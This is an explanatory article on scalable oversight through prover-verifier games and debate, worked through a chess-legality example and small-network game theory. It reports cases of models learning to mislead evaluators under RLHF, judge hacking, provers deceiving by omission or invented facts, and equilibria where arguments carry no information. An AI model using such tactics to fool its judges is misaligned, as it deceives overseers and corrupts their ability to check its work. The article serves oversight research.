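# Training AI by argument: the prover and skeptic game over chess moves, and why it collapses into one-sided persuasion

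## How a model can be trained by arguing with another

Training by argument is a method of improving an AI model by having it defend claims to a judge. One model, the prover, argues that a claim is true. The judge, which may be another model or a person, reads the argument and accepts or rejects the claim, and the prover's training depends on the verdict. Researchers have tried this on chess moves, mathematics problems, computer programs and questions about short stories. They hope the prover's arguments will help the judge tell true claims from false ones. They often get a prover that argues equally well for both, and a judge that is fooled by its arguments or starts ignoring them. The game has then collapsed, because the arguments no longer carry information about the truth.

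The training method is reinforcement learning, which works the same way with or without an argument. A model produces a text, some procedure scores it, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. Nobody tells the model how to score well. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the score comes from.

### Being right and being accepted

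For some tasks the score can come from ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of anything the model says to defend its own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring a model trained on competition-style mathematics problems. In the first, a program checks the final answer against a reference answer and gives 1 or 0. In the second, a smaller language model reads the solution and votes eight times on whether it is correct. The score is the share of favorable votes, so six favorable votes give 0.75.

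The program rewards true answers, while the voting model rewards any answer it accepts. If the voting model makes no mistakes, the two rewards are the same. But if it accepts a wrong solution that looks right, that solution earns as much as a right one, and training will push the prover towards such solutions if they are easier to find. Raising one's score through the judge's errors is called judge hacking.

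In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured with real people how far the two kinds of reward can diverge in ordinary practice. (In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from human ratings or, more often, from a model that imitates them.) One of their models chose an answer to a question about a long passage and argued for it; another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved the question-answering model's output 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on which of two rewards was used in training, and the programs 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with one of those rewards, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 65.1%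 of the time, up from 41.0% before training.

Nobody had instructed these models to mislead. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model, which was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators thought of. The models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but supervisors who lack time or knowledge are the ones who need help judging a model's work.

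### Arguments that a judge can check

Researchers expect AI systems to take on more work that their supervisors cannot do. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor still correctly judge a stronger system's work. Most of these methods rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person may be unable to steer the robot through the backflip but can still see immediately whether it succeeded.

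A more everyday example is the claim that a printed page contains a misspelled word. Finding the word may require reading the whole page, but if a prover points to it, the judge only has to look it up in a dictionary. The word is checkable evidence, meaning a part of the argument that the judge can test with little effort and without trusting the prover.

The opposite claim, that the page contains no misspelling, is harder to support because there is nothing to point to. A second advocate can help by acting as an opponent who scores by finding a misspelled word. If a capable opponent searches and finds none, that is some evidence that the page is clean. The strength of this evidence depends on the opponent's skill, as Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with people at OpenAI, stressed in an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. She said that a single exchange between two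 models gives no particular reason to trust the winner. The exchanges are meant to supply a training signal, and she said one should expect the models to raise the criticisms worth making only after they have been trained for a long time to win.

Researchers build several kinds of game from these roles. The simplest has a prover and a judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the judge a verifier. The verifier earns its reward for correct verdicts, while the prover earns its reward whenever the verdict is "yes", even if the claim is false. The two therefore cooperate on true claims and work against each other on false ones. In the chess game, the prover defends the legality of a move, and the judge, called the skeptic, also asks the questions.

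Consultancy likewise has one adviser and one judge, but the experimenters may assign the adviser the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the wrong answer half of the time and let the judge question the adviser for as long as seemed worthwhile. They meant this setup to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which an expert knows the truth and may be arguing against it. Debate, which Irving and his co-authors proposed as a training method, has two opposed advocates and a separate judge who decides between them.

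In debate, the two advocates are usually copies of one model. Training a model against copies of itself is called self-play, and Go and chess programs reached superhuman strength this way. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves whenever the model does, so nobody has to supply stronger opponents. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the same model wrote solutions in about half of each training batch and attacked solutions in the other half. The judge's votes divided the reward between the two roles, so if a solution received 0.75, its critic received 0.25.

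### Where such a game can settle

Two players who keep adjusting to each other may eventually reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, as is driving on the left in Britain, because a single driver who switches sides does worse. It hardly matters which side a country drives on, but it matters a lot which equilibrium the prover and judge reach, because one possible equilibrium is collapse. If the judge ignores everything the prover sends, the prover gains nothing by making its messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the judge loses nothing by ignoring them. Anil and colleagues point out that this state is stable even in games where a reliable way of exchanging evidence exists, since neither player can bring about such an exchange alone.

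The order in which players commit to their strategies can change this. A teacher who publishes the marking scheme before term is a leader, the player that commits first. Her students are followers, who see the scheme and respond as well as they can. A sensible teacher expects them to study whatever earns marks and chooses the scheme accordingly. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines as the leader's best strategy given that the follower will play its own best response. In an argument game, the natural hope is to have the judge lead. If it commits to a rule that only good evidence can satisfy, a prover that seeks acceptance has to produce good evidence. When the prover leads, it can instead have an incentive to send messages that give the judge no information.

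Computer scientists who study interactive proofs, which are exchanges between a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trusted verifier, require two properties of a good rule for the verifier, or judge. Completeness means that true claims can pass. If the page contains a misspelled word, the prover can point to it and the judge will accept the claim. Soundness means that no argument can get a false claim accepted. If the page has no misspelled words, a judge with a dictionary will reject the claim whichever word the prover picks and however well it argues. Either property is easy to have without the other, since a judge who accepts everything is complete and one who rejects everything is sound.

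When people are the judges, the two conflict, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows with the example of a conference organizer. A language model claims that a long schedule has no conflicts. The organizer tests the claim by picking requirements at random, asking for the relevant entries and comparing them with fixed records, and rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. If the schedule violates at least one of its J requirements, a single random check exposes this with probability at least 1/J. That guarantee is weak for a long schedule with a single clash, and the organizer would have to check nearly everything to be confident of finding it. But if the schedule violates a tenth of its requirements, thirty independent random checks will miss all the violations only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power 30), however long the schedule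 is.

If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability 0.99, a faultless schedule is guaranteed only about a 74% chance of passing thirty checks, even if the model supplies every entry correctly. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail. The classical theory has no such trade-off because it assumes the verifier never makes a mistake.

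### The unaided judge

Researchers can sometimes prove completeness and soundness, but usually not when a language model argues in ordinary prose before a fallible judge. They then have to measure, and the natural way is to compare how accurate the judge's verdicts are with and without the arguments. This matches the aim Anil and colleagues describe for their game, which is to get more reliable answers than the verifier could reach alone. The comparison also reveals collapse, because a judge that has learned to ignore the prover does about as well as it would alone, and a judge fooled by the prover does worse.

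Comparing debate only with another kind of argument doesn't show whether it helps the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But debate clearly beat judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate may therefore look good next to consultancy partly because a consultant assigned the wrong answer misleads the judge.

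Hiding the text from judges also makes it harder to measure what debate adds. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which judges answered questions about a story with 76% accuracy after hearing debaters trained for persuasiveness, and 54% without a debate. The judges without a debate had not read the story, and their score was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gain must come from the debaters telling the judges what the story says, and it is hard to tell from these two figures how much comes from the contest between them.

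*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises this objection in general form and proposes measuring instead how much better an adviser scores by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Suppose a judge ends up 80% confident in the true answer when the adviser defends it, and 60% confident in the false answer when the adviser defends that. The adviser can fool this judge but scores higher by defending the true answer, so training would push it to do that. The measure bears directly on what a prover will learn, but it does not show whether the judge's verdicts are accurate, so it seems better to use it alongside the unaided baseline than in place of it.

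A judge that is very bad at solving a problem may still be fairly good at spotting a wrong solution. In one of the pairings that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, the judge could solve only 12.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles on its own, but its job was to say whether another model's solution was right. For that job, the fair "unaided" baseline is a judge that sees the problem and the proposed solution but no argument about either, and the paper includes one.

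The simplest design asks the same judge twice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started low because the study was designed so that about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. One of the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4, finished well above the people, but its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The final scores alone would not have shown this drop, which is a little short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.068).

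Comparing a judge's accuracy with and without the arguments measures the players at only one stage of training. Further training changes them in whatever direction raises their reward, so arguments that inform a judge at the start may deceive the same judge later. When Kenton and colleagues trained their mathematics model on the judge's votes with no critic present, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between fully trained debaters than on debates between the same models earlier in training, with no such improvement for consultants. The comparison is therefore worth repeating throughout training.

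An experimenter needs ground truth to answer it, if only to grade the verdicts. Researchers therefore test these games on problems with known answers, where a program could have supplied the reward without any argument, but they hope to use the games on problems without known answers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studies ethics and law, told Quanta Magazine that results from tests with clearly right and wrong answers may not carry over to questions that are gray or need nuance. The objection is fair, and no experiment on mathematics can answer it. Starting with clear answers still has a modest advantage, because if a game collapses even there, the experimenter can see it. Chess is convenient because a short program can decide whether a move is legal.

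## A prover and a skeptic argue over a chess move

The chess game starts from a position and a proposed move. The prover earns a reward if the skeptic accepts the move as legal, and the skeptic may question the prover before ruling. A rules program that takes no part in the conversation determines whether the move is legal. The game is an informal proposal that doesn't specify what the skeptic is rewarded for or how much of the board it can see, though these two details turn out to matter most.

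Legality suits this kind of contest because some of the rules are obvious and others are easy to miss. A piece must obviously move the way its type allows and land on a square that none of its own side's pieces occupies. But the move also must not leave the mover's own king under attack, and checking this may require looking at pieces far from the one that moves. A prover can therefore talk about how the piece moves and leave out whether the king is safe.

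### The pinned knight

White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4, Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8, and the board is otherwise empty. The letters a to h name the columns, or files, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counted from White's side. It is White's turn, and the proposed move is knight to f6.

The prover might argue that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, that f6 lies two rows up and one file across from e4, and that f6 is empty. From there the knight attacks the black king, giving check, and also attacks the rook. All of this is true and makes the move sound excellent, but the move is illegal. Only the knight stands between the rook on e8 and the white king on e1, so if it leaves the file, the rook attacks the king. Chess players call this a pin. Every knight move ends on a different file, so this knight has no legal move.

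If a black pawn stood on e6, it would block the rook, and knight to f6 would be legal. The prover can give the same speech word for word in both positions, and the speech is true in both, so a skeptic that hears only the speech cannot tell whether the move is legal. When the move is illegal, the prover can mislead the skeptic without lying, by leaving out the e-file.

A skeptic that knows some chess could notice the omission. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* recommends this kind of inference, which it calls reasoning "from absence", in its instructions for a judge who hears a single adviser. The judge should rule against the adviser if it would have had stronger arguments when defending the correct side. A prover with a pawn on e6 could have mentioned it, so the omission suggests that the pawn isn't there. This works as long as the prover only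 omits things. But if the skeptic starts rejecting speeches that don't mention a blocked file, training will reward the prover for adding "and a pawn on e6 blocks the rook" in both positions.

The same difficulty arises when the skeptic asks questions. It can ask what stands between the rook and the king, and the prover can answer that a pawn does. Unless the skeptic can test that answer, it only has another claim from the prover.

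### How the speech loses its value

A made-up example shows how the speech stops being informative. Suppose 60% of the proposed moves are legal and the skeptic cannot see the board. Early in training, the prover gives a confident speech for 90% of the legal moves and 60% of the illegal ones, and hesitates over the rest. This difference is plausible because a model that has read a lot of chess commentary may write more fluently about moves that people really play.

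Of 1,000 proposed moves, 600 are legal and 400 are illegal. The prover gives the confident speech for 540 of the legal moves and 240 of the illegal ones. Hearing the speech therefore raises the probability that the move is legal from 60% to 69% (540 of 780). Hesitation is more informative, since only 27% of the moves the prover hesitates over are legal (60 of 220). The skeptic does best to accept after a confident speech and reject after hesitation, which makes it right 700 times in 1,000. If it accepted every move, it would be right 600 times.

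The prover gets 780 acceptances out of 1,000 under this rule, and it loses a reward each time it hesitates. A confident speech earns as much for an illegal move as for a legal one, so training makes confident speeches more common for both. The table shows this change, assuming the skeptic responds as well as it can at each stage.

| Legal moves defended confidently | Illegal moves defended confidently | Chance that a confidently defended move is legal | Skeptic's accuracy | Moves accepted |
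|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 94% | 54% |
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 82% | 66% |
| 90% | 60% | 69% | 70% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

In the last row, the speech accompanies every move. The probability that a move is legal given the speech is back at 60%, the same as before the prover spoke, so the speech gives the skeptic no information about whether the move is legal.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a move is legal after the speech equal the odds before it times the ratio of how often the speech accompanies legal moves to how often it accompanies illegal ones. The starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The early ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, also 1.5, so the odds rise to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The quality of the speech isn't part of the calculation, so a prover could become far more eloquent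 during training and still drive the ratio to 1.

Once the prover defends every move confidently and the skeptic accepts every move, neither gains by changing alone. If the skeptic rejected everything, it would be right only 40% of the time. If it went back to accepting confident speeches and rejecting hesitant ones, its accuracy would stay at 60%, because it no longer hears any hesitant ones. The prover already gets every move accepted, so it has nothing more to gain. If it resumed hesitating over illegal moves, a skeptic that accepts everything would still accept them, but one that paid attention would start rejecting them, and the prover would lose reward.

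When 40% of the moves are legal instead of 60%, the game still collapses, but a skeptic that learns nothing from the speeches now does best to reject every move, so the prover earns nothing. The prover would be better off if the skeptic trusted it on the legal moves, but training can't reward it for honesty while the skeptic rejects honest speeches too. If the skeptic did begin to trust confident speeches, the prover would earn more by making them for illegal moves as well, and the trust would not last. Having the skeptic lead can get the players out of this situation, under conditions that Anil and colleagues work out for their own games.

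### What to reward the skeptic for

Rewarding the skeptic for finding fault would be a mistake in this game, because the skeptic also gives the verdict. If every rejection earned a reward, the skeptic would learn to reject every move, and it would be right only 40% of the time because 60% of the moves are legal. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes the related danger that an AI trained only to argue against options could come up with clever arguments that convince a human against almost anything. The skeptic wouldn't need clever arguments, since it has nobody to convince. Rewarding a player for refutation makes more sense when someone else gives the verdict.

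Rewarding the skeptic for correct verdicts instead, with the rules program as the grader, removes the bias towards rejection but doesn't give the skeptic any information. If it cannot see the board and the prover defends every move alike, its best strategy is to accept everything, which makes it right 60% of the time. Penalizing one kind of error more heavily doesn't help. If the penalty for accepting an illegal move is more than one and a half times the penalty for rejecting a legal one, the skeptic switches to rejecting everything and still ignores what the prover says.

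If the skeptic can see the whole board, it may be able to learn which moves are legal directly from the program's grades, without the prover. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) provides some evidence that models can learn the rules this way. He trained KinGPT, a very small language model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with the best move in each, with no rules or arguments. Two versions trained on more than 13 million positions produced legal moves 98.5% and 99.5% of the time on a set of checkmate puzzles. A third version, trained on about 55,000 positions, did so only 28.3% of the time, so the model did need the data.

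Producing one legal move is easier than judging whether any proposed move is legal, so KinGPT's figures don't fully show what a skeptic could learn. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested something closer to the skeptic's task in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a small language model to a strong chess-playing network and trained the connection on questions with program-generated answers. Some of the questions asked for every legal move of a particular piece. On new questions about legal moves, captures and checks in the current position, the model was right 99% of the time. The training needed only questions and correct answers, although the chess network probably supplied much of the necessary information, since earlier research had found that its internal states encode the available legal moves.

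A skeptic with the full board and enough graded examples could reach 99% accuracy while ignoring the prover completely. An experimenter who looked only at the final accuracy would wrongly credit the prover's arguments. Comparing the result with the unaided baseline would reveal the mistake, provided that the skeptic without a prover had received the same amount of training.

Arguments help when the skeptic can check a small claim about the board but cannot work out the whole position. Suppose that every disputed move depends on whether something blocks a file, as in the example, and that the prover must list what will stand on each square between the rook and the king (e7, e6, e5, e4, e3 and e2) after the move. With the pawn on the board, an accurate list shows a pawn on e6 and supports the prover's claim. Without the pawn, an accurate list shows six empty squares, which means the move is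 illegal, so the prover can get it accepted only by inventing a piece. If the skeptic catches 90% of these inventions and accepts every accurate list, it judges all of the legal moves and 90% of the illegal ones correctly. With 60% of the moves legal and 40% illegal, its accuracy is 60% plus 36%, or 96%.

Even if the skeptic also misread the board and rejected a tenth of the true lists, it would be right 90% of the time, far above the 60% it gets by accepting everything.

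A stricter version of the game suggests that the skeptic needs the prover's help as well as a look at the board. In this version, the skeptic may look at just one square, and the blocking piece, when there is one, is equally likely to stand on any of the five squares apart from the knight's own. Without a prover, the skeptic picks a square and finds the blocker in a fifth of the legal cases. When it finds the square empty, which happens 88% of the time, the move is still more likely legal than not (48 chances in 88), so the best ruling is to accept. The skeptic therefore accepts whatever it sees, and its accuracy remains at 60%. The prover's claim alone wouldn't help either, but when the prover must name the blocking square, the same single look settles every case.

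The prover is still dishonest in this version of the game. It names a blocking piece for every move, legal or illegal, and if the skeptic stopped checking, the lists would be as worthless as the speeches were. A prover defending an illegal move still does better by lying, since one lie in ten is accepted and an honest list never is. A modest penalty is enough to discourage these lies. If acceptance scores 1 and a caught lie carries a penalty of c, a lie scores 0.1 minus 0.9c on average, which is negative once c exceeds one ninth.

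A more serious gap in the scheme is that the prover's list covers only the e-file. If the black pawn stays on e6 and Black also has a bishop on b4, with nothing on c3 or d2, the bishop attacks the white king along the diagonal, and White must deal with that attack on this move. Knight to f6 neither captures the bishop nor blocks the diagonal, so it is illegal. But the prover can give a true list for the e-file, and the skeptic, after checking it and finding the pawn, will accept the illegal move.

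To close the gap, the experimenter would have to require an account of every black piece that might reach the king, and the skeptic would have to check that the prover had not left one out. A single counterexample refutes "nothing attacks the king", just as a single typo refutes "this page has no misspelled words", so the experimenter could give this check to a separate opponent, who would only have to mention the bishop. Or the experimenter could keep adding required entries until the skeptic has checked everything that legality depends on, but then the skeptic would be carrying out the rules program by hand, using entries the prover supplies.

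### The Skeptic in the philosophy of logic

Philosophers have used the same two characters to explain what a mathematical proof is. In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as a dialogue between Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic, who wants to prevent this, though not "at all costs". She takes the names from computer science, where the earliest use she knows of is from 2006.

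Prover first asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then makes statements that are supposed to follow from them. Skeptic can grant premises, ask for clarification when a step is unclear, and offer a counterexample when a step does not follow. A counterexample is a situation in which everything granted so far is true and the next statement is false. If no step has a counterexample, Prover wins whatever Skeptic does.

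Prover argues that the knight's move is legal because knights move that way and f6 is empty. Dutilh Novaes's Skeptic can reply with a counterexample, a position where both premises are true but the move is illegal because the knight is pinned. Skeptic can give this reply even when the real board has a pawn on e6 and the move is legal, because the argument is still bad when its conclusion is true. A skeptic rewarded for correct verdicts would accept the bad argument whenever the move was probably legal, because its reward depends only on the verdict.

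The request for clarification matters just as much to her account. She imagines a Prover who gets Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then announces Fermat's Last Theorem as the next step. No counterexample exists, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, so a purely adversarial Skeptic would have to accept it. But the proof would be useless, because it would not show why the theorem is true. Skeptic may therefore require Prover to break the leap into smaller steps that are each convincing. She calls the dialogues "semi-adversarial" because the players compete over each step but share the larger aim of finding out what follows from the premises.

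Requiring the prover to list the squares on the e-file builds this kind of clarification in from the start. The prover has claimed that the king is safe, and must break that claim into parts small enough to test. Dutilh Novaes thinks something similar happened to proof itself. Only Prover speaks in a written proof, but the requirement that every step be immune to counterexamples and detailed enough for its readers replaces Skeptic's challenges.

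Her account only partly fits the chess game. Her Skeptic grants the premises and checks only what follows from them. But a move's legality depends on what is actually on the board, and a prover can argue flawlessly from a pawn that doesn't exist, so the chess skeptic has to check facts as well as steps. Her Skeptic also aims by definition to block bad arguments and let good ones through, while the chess skeptic has to acquire its aims through training. That training relies only on reward, and none of the reward schemes considered above rewards good arguments as such. The requirement to list the squares partly helps, because it makes bad arguments fail more often.

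### Language models and legal moves

Running the game with language models requires a prover that understands the board better than the skeptic does. Published results suggest such pairs are easy to find, although the strongest models have improved quickly.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models by having them play games through a rules program. On each turn a model could ask for the current board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move. If the move was illegal, the program returned a message naming the move and the position, and the model could try again. A model that failed three times at the same step lost the game. The opponent moved at random, so the test mostly measured whether a model could finish a game. Failures to follow the instructions ended 71.9% of the games played by ordinary language models and 24.4% of those played by models trained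 to reason at length before answering. These failures include badly formatted replies as well as illegal moves, so the percentages overstate how often the models misunderstood the rules.

The list of legal moves made a large difference to some models. Counting a draw as half a win, Grok 3 Mini scored 63.3% with the list and 36.7% without it. o4-mini dropped only from 95.0% to 86.7%, a difference of two or three results over 30 games, which may be chance.

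All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues tested newer ones and estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. A player that kept proposing illegal moves could hardly reach those ratings. On 1,000 positions from human games, the two models' first recommended moves avoided a serious mistake 86.8% and 89.0% of the time, so presumably at least that share of the moves was legal. Both models used a high reasoning setting. When the researchers collected 15,000 sample analyses from GPT-5.6 Sol at a low setting, the model recommended a move that was both legal and reasonably good in only 8,602 of them.

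Smaller models do much worse, and training on chess does not always fix this. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) followed one model through several training recipes and tested it on 100 positions. The model's moves were legal 38% of the time after imitation learning alone, and 61% of the time after the best recipe, which included reinforcement learning. Throughout, it found the best move in only 9 or 10% of the positions, so it was learning to follow the rules without getting noticeably better at chess. A strong current model as prover and a small one as skeptic would therefore give the imbalance the game needs, at least until the skeptic had trained on enough graded positions to learn the rules.

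If the aim is only to get legal moves, though, a program that checks them exactly works better than any argument. Tang tested this with RedPajama 3B, a general language model from 2023, on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. With a single attempt, the model gave a legal move 19.3% of the time. When he added a checker that rejected illegal moves, explained what was wrong and allowed up to ten attempts in total, the figure rose to 95.3%.

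Some of that gain comes from the extra attempts. Given ten tries and no feedback, the same model produced at least one legal move in 50.8% of the positions, so a fair estimate of the feedback's effect is the increase from 50.8% to 95.3%. Feedback didn't help a version of the model that other researchers had already trained on chess, which reached 99.5% with ten plain attempts and 98.3% with the checker's explanations. But even when its explanations don't help, the checker is still needed to identify which of the ten attempts are legal.

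A program can catch every false claim about whether a chess move is legal, using almost no compute, and no argument can change its verdict. A skeptic that catches 90% of false claims is poor by comparison, so chess legality is useful for testing training by argument but isn't a practical application of it.

A rules program can't settle every question about chess. One such question is which move is good, and people have tested whether players can benefit from advice about this when the adviser may be lying. Another is why a move is good. Bhaskar and colleagues built a model that explains its moves in prose, and an early version wrote fluent explanations while recommending illegal moves. They improved it over seven rounds, each time using the chess engine Stockfish to filter out explanations that recommended bad moves. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, but its explanations did not improve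 as much. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations on whether they used chess concepts correctly and avoided inventing things, the finished model scored 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol's own. GPT-5.6 Sol may have graded itself generously, so the real gap could be smaller. Still, Stockfish couldn't reject false reasons for good moves, and the researchers say that invented patterns can pass from one round of training to the next.

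## Small networks that learn to send and check proofs

The chess game doesn't specify exactly how each player is rewarded or which of them commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues specified both in their prover-verifier game and could then prove which versions of it collapse. They also trained small neural networks to play it. The prover sees a yes-or-no problem and sends a single message, which may be a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. The verifier, or judge, reads the message and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier may also see the problem, but it is too weak to solve it alone.

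### Two losses that differ in one place

A network learns by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, to lower a score called the loss. Write x for the problem, z for the prover's message, and v(answer | x, z) for the probability the verifier gives to an answer. The two losses are:

verifier's loss = average of −log v(correct answer | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log v("yes" | x, z)

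With natural logarithms, −log of a probability is 0 at a probability of 1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The verifier therefore has some loss when it is unsure and a much larger loss when it is confidently wrong. The prover's loss is calculated the same way, but always as though "yes" were the correct answer. The two losses are identical on true cases, but on false cases lowering one raises the other.

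It matters who commits first because the players' interests overlap on true cases. In a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, the order wouldn't matter, because committing publicly to a strategy neither helps nor hurts a player. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), a paper on checking quantum computations, restates this standard result.

### Eight orders of play

A player commits by fixing its weights. Either the prover or the verifier may commit first, or both may commit at once. The players may also learn the problem instance (a particular problem and its correct answer) at different points in this sequence, for a total of eight orderings. For each ordering, Anil and colleagues asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

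| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
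| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier fixes its weights after the instance is known. If the instance is a particular image and the correct answer is "yes", any weights that make the network always answer "yes" give a loss of 0, but the verifier has learned nothing about checking. For the next instance it would choose new weights, perhaps ones that always answer "no". If the verifier must fix its weights before it sees the instance, the same weights have to work for every problem that might come up, so a rule for checking messages becomes useful.

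Flood-the-zone occurs when the prover commits to a strategy first and the verifier then chooses its best response, both before the instance is known. Anil and colleagues took the name from the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. Suppose half of the cases are true. If the prover's messages are informative enough for the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on true cases and 0.1 on false ones, the prover's loss is 0.11 on true cases and 2.30 on false ones, an average of 1.20. If the messages are uninformative, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 in every case, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does better by sending uninformative messages, although this raises the verifier's loss from 0.11 to 0.69.

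The same holds for other numbers. When the verifier responds as well as it can, the average probability it gives to "yes" equals the share of true cases, whatever the prover sends. Informative messages only spread its answers around that average. An answer below the average raises the prover's loss more than an answer equally far above it lowers the loss, so any spread raises the prover's average loss.

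This conclusion depends on the logarithm. If the prover's reward depended only on whether the verifier accepted or rejected a claim, a prover that committed to its strategy first might reveal a little information. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims are true and the verifier accepts any claim that is more likely true than false. Without useful messages, it rejects everything. A prover that commits to endorsing all 400 true claims and 390 of the 600 false ones gets 790 acceptances, because slightly more than half of the endorsed claims are true. But the verifier hardly benefits, since it is now right 610 times instead of 600.

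When both players commit at the same time, they are no longer forced into flood-the-zone, but they can still settle into collapse, where the verifier ignores the messages and the prover puts no information in them. Each then has a loss of 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem. A good protocol is also an equilibrium, but the players may not reach it.

### Why it helps to let the verifier lead

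Suppose the verifier can commit first to a checking rule. It will answer 0.95 when it receives a valid proof and 0.05 otherwise, and only true claims have valid proofs. If half of the claims are true, a prover that sends valid proofs for them has an average loss of 1.52 (0.05 on the true claims and 3.00 on the false ones). Without valid proofs its loss would be 3.00, so the prover will send them.

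The prover would do better if the verifier ignored it, which would give it a loss of 0.69, but the verifier has already committed to its strategy. The verifier's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. A verifier that moves first can predict this, so it has a reason to stop ignoring the prover that it lacked when both moved at once, and the outcome where it ignores the prover is no longer an equilibrium.

Anil and colleagues prove more generally that if the verifier can carry out some complete and sound checking rule, and commits to its rule before seeing the instance, then every equilibrium with the verifier leading is complete and sound. A complete and sound rule would bring the verifier's loss to 0, since the prover would respond to it with correct proofs. Any rule that sometimes rejects a provable claim or accepts a false one leaves the verifier with a positive loss, so it would switch to one that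 doesn't.

The theorem has a problem when the verifier gives "yes" a probability of exactly 0 on false claims. The prover's average loss is then infinite whatever it does on true claims, so it has no reason to prove anything. Keeping the verifier slightly unsure, as in the example with 0.95 and 0.05, restores the incentive. Anil and colleagues add a term to the verifier's training loss that keeps it unsure.

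The assumption that a perfect checking rule exists matters more. The theorem guarantees that a leading verifier will find such a rule if one is available to it, but guarantees nothing otherwise. In the chess game, a skeptic that cannot see the board would have nothing to check, even if it led.

Later researchers have kept the verifier as leader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves its guarantees for equilibria in which the verifier leads, even when the answer may be wrong. But the best leader depends on the game. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover faces a second model that estimates how likely its claims are to be true. The prover leads in this game because a prover that always answers correctly wins against any such opponent.

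### A one-bit problem

A theorem about equilibria doesn't show that training will reach one. To study training exactly, Anil and colleagues reduced the game to a single bit. The prover receives a 0 or a 1 and sends a token to the verifier, which must identify the bit from the token alone. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer 1 every time.

The prover cannot send the token "1" when the bit is 0, and it cannot send "0" when the bit is 1, but it may send any of the other tokens at any time. The token "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1. The setup resembles a binary erasure channel, which sometimes loses a bit but never flips it, and the other tokens act as erasures.

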